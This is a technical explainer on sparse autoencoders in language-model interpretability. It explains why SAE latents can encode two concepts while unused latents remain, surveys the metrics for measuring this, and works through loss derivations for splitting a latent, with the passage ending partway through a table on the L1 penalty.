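# Why sparse autoencoder features keep encoding two concepts when unused features are available

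## Sparse autoencoders, sparsity and dead latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into an activation, a long list of numbers that means little to a human reader. An SAE rewrites that list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept, such as French text or the Golden Gate Bridge, so that a person can tell what the network is representing.

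The hidden units of an SAE are called latents. Many latents match a single concept, but others respond to two or more unrelated ones and are called polysemantic. Here, "multimodal latent" means the same thing, although in this field "multimodal" normally describes something that handles both text and images. Polysemantic latents occur even in SAEs where thousands or millions of other latents never respond to anything. Training can end with one latent still encoding two concepts, even though an idle latent could apparently take over one of them.

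### Superposition

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons turned out to be poor units for interpreting a network. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers that brought the method to language models, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Many neurons are polysemantic in this way. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap.

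A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Concepts represented along these directions interfere with one another, because a reading along one concept's direction also picks up a little of any other concept that is active. If concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, they are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small readings that remain.

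In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

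*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a still smaller example. Two concepts, each present independently with probability $p$, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are 1 if their concept is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive $h$ is read as the first concept and a negative $h$ as the second. This fails only when both are present, because then $h = 0$ and both look absent. The expected total squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a code that stores one concept perfectly and ignores the other. At $p = 0.01$, the shared code's error is fifty times smaller.

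Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating two perpendicular directions by 45° makes each of two neurons respond to both concepts, although the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. Their definition therefore requires overlapping directions from which a single decoder can still recover the concepts. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. These models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. Tokens can be counted, but nobody knows how many abstract concepts a language model represents, so nobody knows how large an SAE would have to be to give each concept its own latent.

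### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Dictionary learning assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a long unknown list, and tries to recover that list from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary learning algorithms before settling on the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find concepts that the network itself can't extract from its activations. An SAE's encoder resembles an ordinary network layer, so it should be about as powerful as one.

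The SAE has two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, a vector of $d$ numbers taken from one place in the studied network. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has $m$ rows, one for each latent, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a vector of $m$ biases. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero. What comes out, $z$, holds the activations of the $m$ latents, none of them negative, and a latent fires on an input when its entry in $z$ is above zero. The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ has one column for each latent, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. (Some versions subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding. The effect is the same as a different choice of $b_{\text{enc}}$.)

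Each latent thus has two directions, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ for detection and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for reconstruction. The better $x$ lines up with the row, the larger the latent's pre-activation, which is the input to $\sigma$. When the latent fires, the SAE adds the column to the output, scaled by the latent's activation. In most designs the row and column are separate parameters, so they can point in different directions.

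Training adjusts all of these parameters to minimise a loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The first term is the squared length of the residual $x - \hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. $S(z)$ penalizes latent activity, and its weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. Designs that enforce sparsity through $\sigma$ omit this penalty. Some designs include $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, to bring inactive latents back into use.

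The training loss has no term for meaning, so a low loss doesn't guarantee the hoped-for result that each latent matches one concept. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, note that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its directions densely over the whole space, yet reveal no structure. This is also the reason to call an SAE's units "latents". Much of the literature uses "feature" both for these units and for the concepts in the network, but SAE studies have to test whether the two coincide.

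### Width, L0 and the rules that control sparsity

An SAE's width, $m$, is the total number of latents in its dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of latents active per input. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives this definition in its study of how to choose L0.

SAEs have far more latents than fire on any one token. For *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's open suite of SAEs, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, including versions with 16 thousand and 262 thousand latents. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), their target L0 ranges from 10–20 in the sparsest setting to 60–150 in the loosest. With 262 thousand latents and an L0 of 60, about one latent in four thousand fires on a given token.

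Four rules for controlling sparsity recur in the literature, and they differ in what they hold down.

The original design of Bricken and colleagues uses an **L1 penalty**. Here $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and $S(z)$ is the sum of all latent activations. The penalty controls total activation directly and L0 only indirectly.

**TopK.** Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and define $\sigma$ to keep the $K$ largest pre-activations on each input and set the rest to zero, which fixes the number of active latents per input.

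In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) keep the largest $n \times K$ activations across a batch of $n$ inputs. This controls the average number of active latents per input but lets the number vary between inputs. Their SAE used one latent on some inputs and more than eighty on others.

**JumpReLU.** *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$. The latent outputs zero when its pre-activation is below the threshold and the unchanged pre-activation when it is above. The penalty $S(z)$ counts the active latents directly, so each active latent adds $\lambda$ to the loss.

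The L1 penalty has two side effects that the later rules were designed to remove. It penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so training pushes activations below the values that would reconstruct best, an effect known as shrinkage. The penalty can also be reduced without making the activations any sparser, because halving every activation and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves the output unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each decoder column at length one. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) instead multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder column inside the penalty.

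Increasing sparsity worsens reconstruction under any sparsity rule. Anthropic's team trained SAEs with 131,072 latents on a four-layer transformer, raising $\lambda$ from 2 to 5 to 10. L0 fell from about 82 to 33 to 9, and the normalised reconstruction error rose from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. This trade-off encourages solutions in which each active latent contributes as much as possible to the reconstruction.

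### Dead latents

A dead latent is one that fires on no input in a large sample. Gao and colleagues use a sample of ten million tokens, as do Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A latent for a concept that appears once in a hundred million tokens would probably be counted as dead in a sample this size, though there may be nothing wrong with it.

A large share of an SAE's latents can be dead. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and found about 2% of latents dead at a width of one million, 35% at four million, and 65%, or some 22 million latents, at 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead when they took no countermeasures. By initializing the encoder better and adding an auxiliary loss aimed at dead latents, they reduced the share to 7% in an SAE of 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

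The number of dead latents depends on more than an SAE's width. In Anthropic's earlier runs on small transformers, the training recipe behind Templeton and colleagues' SAEs had left under 1% of latents dead. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. For every language model they tried, they could find a configuration with no dead latents. SAE training therefore doesn't inevitably leave many latents dead, and a mixed latent in an SAE with no dead latents needs a different explanation from one in an SAE with many.

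### The puzzle

The studied network has more concepts than neurons, which explains why some neurons encode several concepts. The same explanation would apply to SAE latents that encode several concepts if every latent were in use. Dead latents seem to rule it out, because they suggest that the SAE has spare capacity.

In this example, an SAE has two latents, and two unrelated concepts, A and B, never appear on the same input. The table compares the mixed arrangement with the one a researcher would want.

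| Input contains | Mixed: latent 1 | Mixed: latent 2 | Split: latent 1 | Split: latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| B | fires | silent | silent | fires |

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a numerical example of this in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Concept A is the direction (1, 0), concept B is (0, 1), and a TopK rule allows one active latent per input. In the mixed arrangement, latent 1 has an activation of 1 for either concept, so the decoder produces the same output for both. The best such output is the midpoint, (½, ½), which gives a squared error of ½ for each concept and a total of 1. In the split arrangement, each latent reproduces its own concept exactly and the total error is 0. Exactly one latent fires on each input in both arrangements, so splitting the concepts removes the error without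 raising L0.

Described this way, the mixed latent looks like a plain mistake. That conclusion depends on three premises, which the following sections test.

Splitting the latent lowers the loss in the example, where the two concepts are at right angles, equally common and never present together, and the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are concepts. Splitting may not lower the loss in a language model, where concepts overlap, vary hugely in frequency and often occur together, and the sparsity rule may penalize keeping them apart.

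Simon and colleagues treat dead latents as usable capacity that the dictionary wastes. By their reckoning, an SAE with 32 thousand latents, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts, so the remaining latents have to cover the rest, possibly by mixing concepts again. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that resetting dead latents during training gave better results, which suggests that at least some of them could be put to use. This doesn't show that every dead latent could take over one of the two concepts in a particular mixed latent, or that a shortage of latents is what limits the SAE. Under TopK, for instance, a revived latent still has to compete for one of the $K$ places on each input.

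*Training may not reach the split.* Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an SAE, changes the parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss, so it may miss a better arrangement if no downhill path leads there. Going from the mixed columns of the table to the split ones takes two coordinated changes, since latent 1 has to stop responding to B and latent 2 has to start. Latent 2 is inactive on every input, so the gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to its weights is zero.

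## What counts as one latent encoding two concepts

The two-latent example listed its concepts, so it was clear that latent 1 encoded two of them. A researcher studying a real SAE has no such list, only the inputs on which each latent fires. Several kinds of latent fire on inputs that look unrelated without encoding two separate concepts. In most of these cases, moving half of the inputs to a dead latent would fix nothing.

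### Three conditions

A latent $i$ is multimodal if there are two concepts, A and B, that meet three conditions:

- The latent fires on A without B and on B without A, in both cases much more often than on inputs with neither. In symbols, $P(z_i > 0 \mid A, \neg B)$ and $P(z_i > 0 \mid B, \neg A)$ are both far above $P(z_i > 0 \mid \neg A, \neg B)$.
- No single broader concept covers A and B and accounts for what the latent fires on.
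- The studied network represents A and B differently at the layer that feeds the SAE.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the made-up example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. Although both are proper names, the latent still counts as encoding two concepts, because a latent for proper names would also fire on Napoleon and Paris, and this one doesn't.

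Whether two things are unrelated depends on how finely one divides concepts, so Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail. They also consider only inputs on which the latent's activation exceeds a threshold. Without the threshold, a latent that fires strongly on one concept and weakly on various other things would count as mixed.

### Latents that only look mixed

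**A broad concept.** In an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, Zhang and Wang found one latent that fires on "they" and another that fires on "he" and "she". A single latent for all three words would fire on more varied examples than either, but it would encode one concept, the third-person pronoun. That concept also predicts which new words should activate the latent, and no comparable concept covers both Socrates and Los Angeles.

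**A composite latent** fires only when A and B occur together. Zhang and Wang describe a possible latent for colour that fires only in a particular context, such as gendered language. The inputs that activate it most strongly all contain both concepts, so a written explanation would mention both, as it would for a multimodal latent. Removing one concept from the input distinguishes the two types, because the composite latent stops firing while a multimodal latent still fires on the remaining concept.

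**A signed latent** would use positive values for one concept and negative values for another, such as the past tense and the future tense. The shared number $h = f_1 - f_2$ in the earlier superposition example works like this. The SAE designs described so far can't contain such a latent, because their activations are never negative. Where signed units occur, the two concepts push the output in opposite directions and remain distinguishable, whereas a multimodal latent adds the same decoder column whichever of its concepts is present.

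A latent that appears to encode several concepts may cover part of a single circular one. Suppose a network arranges the days of the week in order around a circle, with neighbouring days about 51° apart. A latent whose encoder points at Saturday has a cosine of 1 with Saturday, 0.62 with Friday and Sunday, and a negative cosine with the other four days. With a threshold of zero, it fires on Friday, Saturday and Sunday. These days are part of one two-dimensional concept, so the usual assumption that a concept is a single direction doesn't hold.

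**A latent shared by images and text.** The Golden Gate Bridge latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet fires on both descriptions and pictures of the bridge. It encodes one concept, because both kinds of input represent the same bridge.

### When the network itself doesn't separate the concepts

The third condition rules out pairs of concepts that people distinguish but the network represents with the same direction at a given layer. An SAE computes its latents only from the activation $x$, so if A and B change $x$ in the same way, they change every latent in the same way. A wider SAE or better training wouldn't separate them.

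*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of "space", which can mean outer space or a gap between someone's teeth. When a language model first converts the word into a vector, before any layer has processed the surrounding sentence, the vector is the same for both meanings. An SAE at that point could only have latents for the word, not for its separate meanings, and those latents would be correct.

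Further into the network, the context changes the activation. In an SAE on the fourth layer of GPT-2 small, Minegishi and colleagues looked up which output words the most active latent promotes for each meaning of "space". For outer space, these included "flight" and "gravity", and for a gap, "Layout" and "vacated". Across their whole set of words, SAEs separated different meanings more often from about the sixth of the twelve layers onwards. A latent that covers both meanings could therefore be accurate in an early layer but a failure in a late one. To check a given layer, a researcher can train a simple classifier on its activations and see whether it distinguishes A from B.

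### A score for known concepts

If the concept directions are known, geometry offers a direct measure. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, define the polysemanticity of a dictionary with $m$ latents as

$$P(C) = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_m}{m}, \qquad p_i = 1 - \max_{\ell}\, c_{i\ell}^{2}$$

where $c_{i\ell}$ is the cosine between the direction of latent $i$ and the direction of concept $\ell$. The number $p_i$ records how much of latent $i$'s direction the best-aligned concept leaves unexplained, and $P(C)$ averages this over all latents. A latent that points exactly at one concept contributes 0. One that lies halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each and contributes ½. An equal mixture of $k$ perpendicular concepts contributes $1 - 1/k$. One can apply the formula to the encoder directions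 or the decoder directions, and Mencattini and colleagues also use the sum of the two.

In the example from Tang and colleagues, the mixed latent's decoder points along (½, ½), so it contributes ½ to the average. The other latent never fires, but its direction still enters the average. $P$ is ¼ if that direction matches concept A and ½ if it lies along the diagonal like the mixed latent's, even though the SAE behaves identically in both cases. In an SAE with mostly dead latents, $P$ would therefore mostly describe directions that are never used in reconstruction, unless the average excludes dead latents.

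The score also depends on the list of concepts. If the list contains "they" and "he or she" but no concept for pronouns in general, a latent for pronouns looks like a mixture. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a signed latent that encodes two opposite directions gets a perfect score.

$P$ doesn't depend on when a latent fires, so a latent that adds the directions of A and B to the output gets the same score whether it fires on "A and B" or on "A or B". In the three-concept example that Mencattini and colleagues work out in detail, the mixed latents fire when both concepts are present, so they are composites. A high $P$ is consistent with multimodal latents but doesn't establish that there are any.

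### Explanations and dominant latents

When the concept directions aren't known, researchers usually use automated interpretability. One language model reads examples on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation. A judge, also a language model, then uses the explanation to predict the latent's behaviour on new examples.

Zhang and Wang point out that these scores don't count concepts. A latent with five unrelated concepts can score as well as a latent with one if the explanation lists all five. A score can also be high just because the latent rarely fires. If the Socrates and Los Angeles latent fires on one token in ten thousand, a random sample of text will probably contain neither. A judge that always predicts the latent won't fire will then be right every time, even if the explanation omits Los Angeles.

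Their own method, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), tries to avoid both problems. A latent's dominance is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

$$\bar{\rho}_i = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{z_i(x)}{\sum_j z_j(x)}\right]$$

DAME drops latents that fire in fewer than 80 text sequences, sorts the rest into quarters by dominance and samples 20 latents from each quarter. A language model is told to explain each latent in at most 15 words, based on the latent's 20 strongest sequences. The judge then receives the explanation and three new sequences, one each with high, medium and low activation, and ranks them by activation. A latent's score is the share of questions in which the whole order is correct, which would average one in six with random guessing.

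Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the others, and did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The gap was about six percentage points for BatchTopK SAEs and five for TopK. JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, and neither did Gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Zhang and Wang suspect this is because both groups had very many latents active at once. Results were mixed on larger language models. Dominant latents did worse in 75% of the SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, but in only 42% to 50% of those for three Qwen3 models, no more than expected by chance.

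This gap does not measure the amount of mixing. If dominant latents scored lower because 15 words were too few for all their concepts, longer explanations should have helped them most. Zhang and Wang tried limits of 30 and 60 words on 28 SAEs, and the gap stayed between four and five points. This is a weak test, since the average explanation only grew from 23 words to 35. One dominant latent scored zero even though its explanation, about XML tags and their attributes, seems to describe a single topic. In two SAEs with gaps of about 12 and 10 points, a simpler yes-or-no test on the same latents found practically no gap. In those two, at least, the judge's errors seem to have been about how strongly the dominant latents fire.

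Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang count two latents as redundant if their decoder columns have a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, a latent in the dominant quarter belonged to 1.64 times as many redundant pairs as the average active latent. For example, in one TopK SAE, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They rarely fire together, but their columns have a cosine of 0.74. Adding either column to the network's activations had a similar effect on the one output word Zhang and Wang tested.

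Redundancy is the reverse of multimodality, in which several latents encode the same concept. Both can occur in the same SAE, so two latents could encode one concept while another latent encodes two.

### Synthetic data with more latents than concepts

Zhang and Wang also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 128 known concepts, which let them check whether mixed latents follow "A and B" or "A or B". For each latent in 105 SAEs, they used half the data to find the single concept, the "and" pair and the "or" pair that correlated best with its activation. They then measured those correlations on the other half.

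| Latents | Best single concept | Best "A and B" | Best "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most dominant quarter | 0.447 | 0.143 | 0.616 |
| The rest | 0.273 | 0.067 | 0.363 |

The "or" pairs fit best in both groups, and the "and" pairs fit worst. Composite latents are therefore not the main source of mixing in these SAEs. The comparison somewhat favours "or", because a second concept that activates the latent only occasionally can still raise the correlation. But this result comes closer than any other here to showing latents that are multimodal in the strict sense.

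A second check measured how reliably one concept is present when a latent fires. Let $r$ be the share of a latent's firings on which the concept is present, and $p$ the share of all inputs that contain it. The score is

$$\frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

The measure equals 1 if the latent fires only when the concept is present, and averages 0 if its firing is unrelated to the concept. A latent that covers only part of a concept can still score 1.

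The averages were very low. With 128 latents, one for each concept, the dominant quarter scored 0.094 and the rest 0.104. With 1,024 latents, eight for each concept, the figures were 0.085 and 0.104, so the extra latents did not make these SAEs' latents purer. Any activation above zero counts as firing, so faint stray activations lower the score just as a proper second concept does, and the averages don't separate the two effects.

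### Word meanings and labelled text

Human labels are another substitute for a list of concepts. Minegishi and colleagues built PS-Eval, a test with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each sentence, they record which latent is most active on the word. Ideally, this top latent is the same for both sentences when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning differs. Both halves are necessary because an SAE with random activations would almost always give different top latents, so it would look excellent at separating meanings if the test included only the pairs with different meanings.

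On GPT-2 small, accuracy rose with SAE width, but here too it eventually levelled off, at around 64 times the activation size, or some 49,000 latents. ReLU SAEs had the best F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error about shared top latents, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. The TopK SAEs had between 96 and 384 active latents for an activation of only 768 numbers, so the ranking may not carry over to sparser SAEs.

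If two meanings of a word share the same most active latent, that doesn't prove the latent is multimodal. It might encode the word itself, regardless of meaning, while other latents distinguish the word's meanings. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at the most active latent can mislead.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE latents with the network's own neurons, using labels such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions. For each label, the study took the 80 units with the highest average activation and measured how much these sets overlapped. For four parts of speech, about 38% of the top neurons in Gemma-2-2B were in all four sets. The overlap was about 18% for an SAE with 16 thousand latents, and lower for one with 65 thousand.

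They also measured how differently a unit behaves under each label. Let $f_{i|c}$ be the distribution of unit $i$'s activation on inputs with label $c$, let $k$ be the number of labels, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The separability of the unit is

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{H\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_c f_{i|c}\right) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_c H\!\left(f_{i|c}\right)}{\log_2 k}}$$

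Separability is 0 if the unit behaves identically under every label and 1 if its activations under different labels never overlap. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 classes, the average was 0.405 for neurons, 0.621 for the smaller SAE and 0.680 for the larger one. On emotions the gain was smaller, from 0.322 for neurons to 0.431 for the smaller SAE and 0.446 for the larger one. Higher averages went with more selective removal of a concept from the model's behaviour, so separability has some practical meaning.

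A latent can have high separability and still be multimodal. One that fires at 20 to 30 on sport and at 60 to 70 on business would have a perfect score for those two labels. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest that one might still call such a unit monosemantic. By the definition used here it is multimodal, because it fires on both concepts and adds the same column for both. They also give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall under one label, which can happen by chance when a latent rarely fires. The labels are also coarse, so a latent for two unrelated sports stories would count as pure. The study does support the conclusions that SAE latents mix these broad categories less than neurons do and that a good deal of sharing remains.

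### An audit of the metrics

Because the many measures of polysemanticity are imperfect, Mencattini and colleagues propose a test of which ones track it at all. The test is based on their theory of a trade-off between sparsity, reconstruction and polysemanticity. According to the theory, allowing more active latents or more reconstruction error can lower the minimum polysemanticity that any SAE can achieve, but never raise it.

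They applied this to SAEBench, a public collection of SAEs and metrics. They took every pair in which one SAE had fewer active latents or less error than the other, and was no worse on the other measure. The better SAE should then be the more polysemantic one. A metric's violation rate is the share of these pairs that it ranks in the opposite order. A random metric would have a rate of 0.5.

Automated interpretability had the highest violation rates, 0.89 for TopK SAEs on Gemma and 0.99 for ReLU SAEs, so it nearly always rated the sparser, more accurate SAE as more interpretable. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a known concept, had the lowest rate for TopK SAEs, at 0.35. Its rate for ReLU SAEs was 0.71, so it was also wrong more often than right on those.

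These figures count against the metrics only if the prediction holds for the audited SAEs, and it may not, because the theorem is about the best SAEs achievable within given limits, while the audit compares SAEs produced by ordinary training. In every pair, one SAE matches or beats the other on both sparsity and error. In theory, the inferior SAE could be less polysemantic in exchange for its worse sparsity or error, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for that. It may instead be worse overall, with more mixing as well as more error, in which case automated interpretability ranked the pair correctly. Mencattini and colleagues describe the criterion as necessary but not sufficient, and the audit as evidence of misaligned metrics rather than a definitive measurement of interpretability.

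### Mixed latents alongside dead ones

None of these four studies reports how many multimodal latents there are in SAEs that also have many dead ones, which is the situation in the puzzle. Zhang and Wang come closest, because they measured both interpretability and firing rates in the same collection of SAEs. But almost every latent in their SAEs fired at least once on about 122,000 tokens, whichever sparsity rule the SAE used. The share of latents that fired on fewer than one token in a thousand averaged between 19% and 50%, depending on the family of SAEs. Their results on dominant latents therefore come from SAEs with many rarely used latents but almost no strictly dead ones.

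To count latents that encode two concepts directly, researchers could take a random sample of live latents from an SAE in which a large share of latents is dead. For each sampled latent that appears to have two meanings, they would need inputs that contain each concept without the other, and a test of whether the network's activations distinguish the two. Without this test, the count would include latents whose concepts no dead latent could take over, because the activations don't distinguish them.

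## When splitting a latent lowers the loss

Splitting the mixed latent lowers the loss in the example from Tang and colleagues. One can calculate the exact reduction for any two concepts from the angle between them, their frequencies and the sparsity rule.

### A worked derivation for two concepts

Let A and B have directions $a$ and $b$ of length one, and let $c$ be the cosine between them. The derivation assumes the following:

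- An input contains A with probability $p$, B with probability $q$, or neither, but never both.
- A concept always has strength 1 when it is present.
- No other concept contributes to the activation along these directions.
- The encoder is ideal, meaning that it gives each latent whatever non-negative activation minimises the loss.
- Decoder columns have length one, and there is no constant offset $b_{\text{dec}}$.
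- $c$ is zero or positive. (With a negative $c$, a latent that can't go below zero gains nothing by mixing, and the results are those for $c = 0$.)

Start without a sparsity penalty and with a single latent whose decoder column is $w$. On an input containing A, the best activation is $w \cdot a$, which leaves a squared error of $1 - (w \cdot a)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the error is

$$p\,[1 - (w\cdot a)^2] + q\,[1 - (w\cdot b)^2] = (p+q) - w^\top M w, \qquad M = p\,aa^\top + q\,bb^\top$$

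The best $w$ is the one that makes $w^\top M w$ largest, which is the top eigenvector of $M$. The two non-zero eigenvalues of $M$ add up to $p + q$ and multiply to $pq(1 - c^2)$, so solving the quadratic gives the smallest error one latent can reach:

$$E_1 = \frac{(p+q) - \sqrt{(p-q)^2 + 4pqc^2}}{2}$$

Two latents with columns $a$ and $b$ leave no error, so $E_1$ is also the gain from splitting. The ideal encoder is achievable in this small case. When $c$ is below 1, the encoder row $(a - cb)/(1 - c^2)$ gives exactly 1 on A and 0 on B, and swapping $a$ and $b$ gives the corresponding row for B.

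When the concepts are equally common, $E_1 = p(1-c)$, or $(1-c)/2$ for each input that contains one of them. The mixed latent lies halfway between the two directions. Splitting it saves half of a concept's squared length on each such input at $c = 0$, but only a twentieth at $c = 0.9$.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same $(1-c)/2$ for models that place pictures and captions in one shared space. The assumption that the two concepts never occur together holds automatically there, because each input is either a picture or a caption. The picture and caption directions for the same object category had an average cosine of about 0.49, so mid-range cosines are realistic, at least for two versions of the same concept. The paper's general theorem covers any number of concepts, in the limit where concepts are very rare. If there are enough latents,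 the loss is lowest when every direction has its own. Otherwise some directions have to share a latent, and with equal weights the ones closest in angle tend to share first.

Their experiment on artificial data is harder to interpret than the theorem. They trained one SAE with 8,192 latents on activations built from 3,072 directions, so it had enough latents to represent every direction separately. The SAE still tended to merge a concept's picture and caption directions when these were close but not identical, which made its reconstruction worse. Splitting may lower the loss too little for training to find the split. But each input contained about 15 concepts on average and the SAE allowed 16 active latents, so the limit on active latents also mattered on many inputs.

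### Unequal frequencies

At $c = 0$ the formula reduces to the smaller of $p$ and $q$. The best single latent points exactly at the more common concept and captures none of the rarer one. If the two are equally common, every direction between $a$ and $b$ gives the same error, including $a$ and $b$ themselves.

In the example from Tang and colleagues, the mixed latent ties exactly with a latent that reproduces A perfectly and drops B, since both have a total error of 1. If A were slightly more common, the mixture would no longer be the best use of even a single latent. Training can still get stuck at the mixture when it is not optimal.

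When $c$ is above zero, the best single latent always mixes, though perhaps only a little. With $c = 0.5$, where the two directions are 60° apart:

| A is more common by | Angle from A | Activation on A | Activation on B | Gain from splitting, per input with A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| 10 to 1 | 2.6° | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 |

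The last row shows a problem with measuring mixing by geometry. The latent's direction is almost exactly that of A, and it would add only 0.002 to the sum inside the polysemanticity score of Mencattini and colleagues. But it also fires on B at more than half strength, because B overlaps with A and a partial reconstruction of B is better than none.

The frequency of the rarer concept, B, also limits the gain. A latent pointing at A already limits the error to $q(1-c^2)$, so splitting can't reduce it by more than that. If B occurs once in a million tokens, giving it its own latent reduces the average squared error by at most a millionth of B's squared strength.

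Tang and colleagues show that when concepts are very sparse, the loss breaks up into one term per concept. Each term's weight is how often the concept appears alone, multiplied by its average squared strength. Replacing $p$ and $q$ with these weights removes the assumption that concepts are equally strong, so a rare but strong concept can matter more than a common but faint one.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained one-latent SAEs on two perpendicular concepts, present on 25% and 20% of inputs. When the concepts occurred independently, the latent learned only the more common one, much as expected from the formula. The decoder offset, which the derivation leaves out, learned the other concept at a strength of 0.2. This is as expected, because the best offset for an untracked concept of frequency $q$ has length $q$. The offset removes only a fraction $q$ of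 that concept's error, so it hardly matters for rare concepts.

In the experiment, the latent acquired a negative component of the second concept when that concept was less likely in the presence of the first, probably to cancel the offset where it was too large. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both concepts, whether they were positively or negatively correlated. So in the smallest case, splitting the latent lowers the loss, and training finds the split.

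### Adding the L1 penalty

Now suppose the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of activation, and both concepts are equally common. If a latent's column has a cosine of $s$ with the concept present in the input, the best activation is $s - \lambda/2$ and the loss is $1 - (s - \lambda/2)^2$. A ReLU encoder can produce this activation with a bias of $-\lambda/2$.

A latent devoted to one concept has $s = 1$. The mixed latent halfway between them has $s = r$, where $r = \sqrt{(1+c)/2}$. Subtracting one loss from the other, the gain from splitting is

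$$(1-r)(1+r-\lambda)$$

for each input that contains A or B, as long as $\lambda$ is below $2r$. Above $2r$ the mixed latent never fires, and splitting gains $(1-\lambda/2)^2$ until $\lambda$ reaches 2, where the pure latents go silent as well.

The gain from splitting is $(1 - r^2) - \lambda(1-r)$. The first term is the improvement in reconstruction, which is the same $(1-c)/2$ as before and doesn't depend on $\lambda$. The second term is the increase in the L1 penalty, which arises because a pure latent lines up better with its concept and so fires more strongly. This increase is smaller than the improvement in reconstruction as long as the mixed latent fires, so splitting still lowers the loss, but by less than it would without L1.

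| Cosine $c$ | Gain at $\lambda = 0$ | Gain at $\lambda = 0.5$ | Mixture stable up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.354 | never stable |
| 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.321 | $\lambda = 0.27$ |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.183 | $\lambda = 1.15$ |
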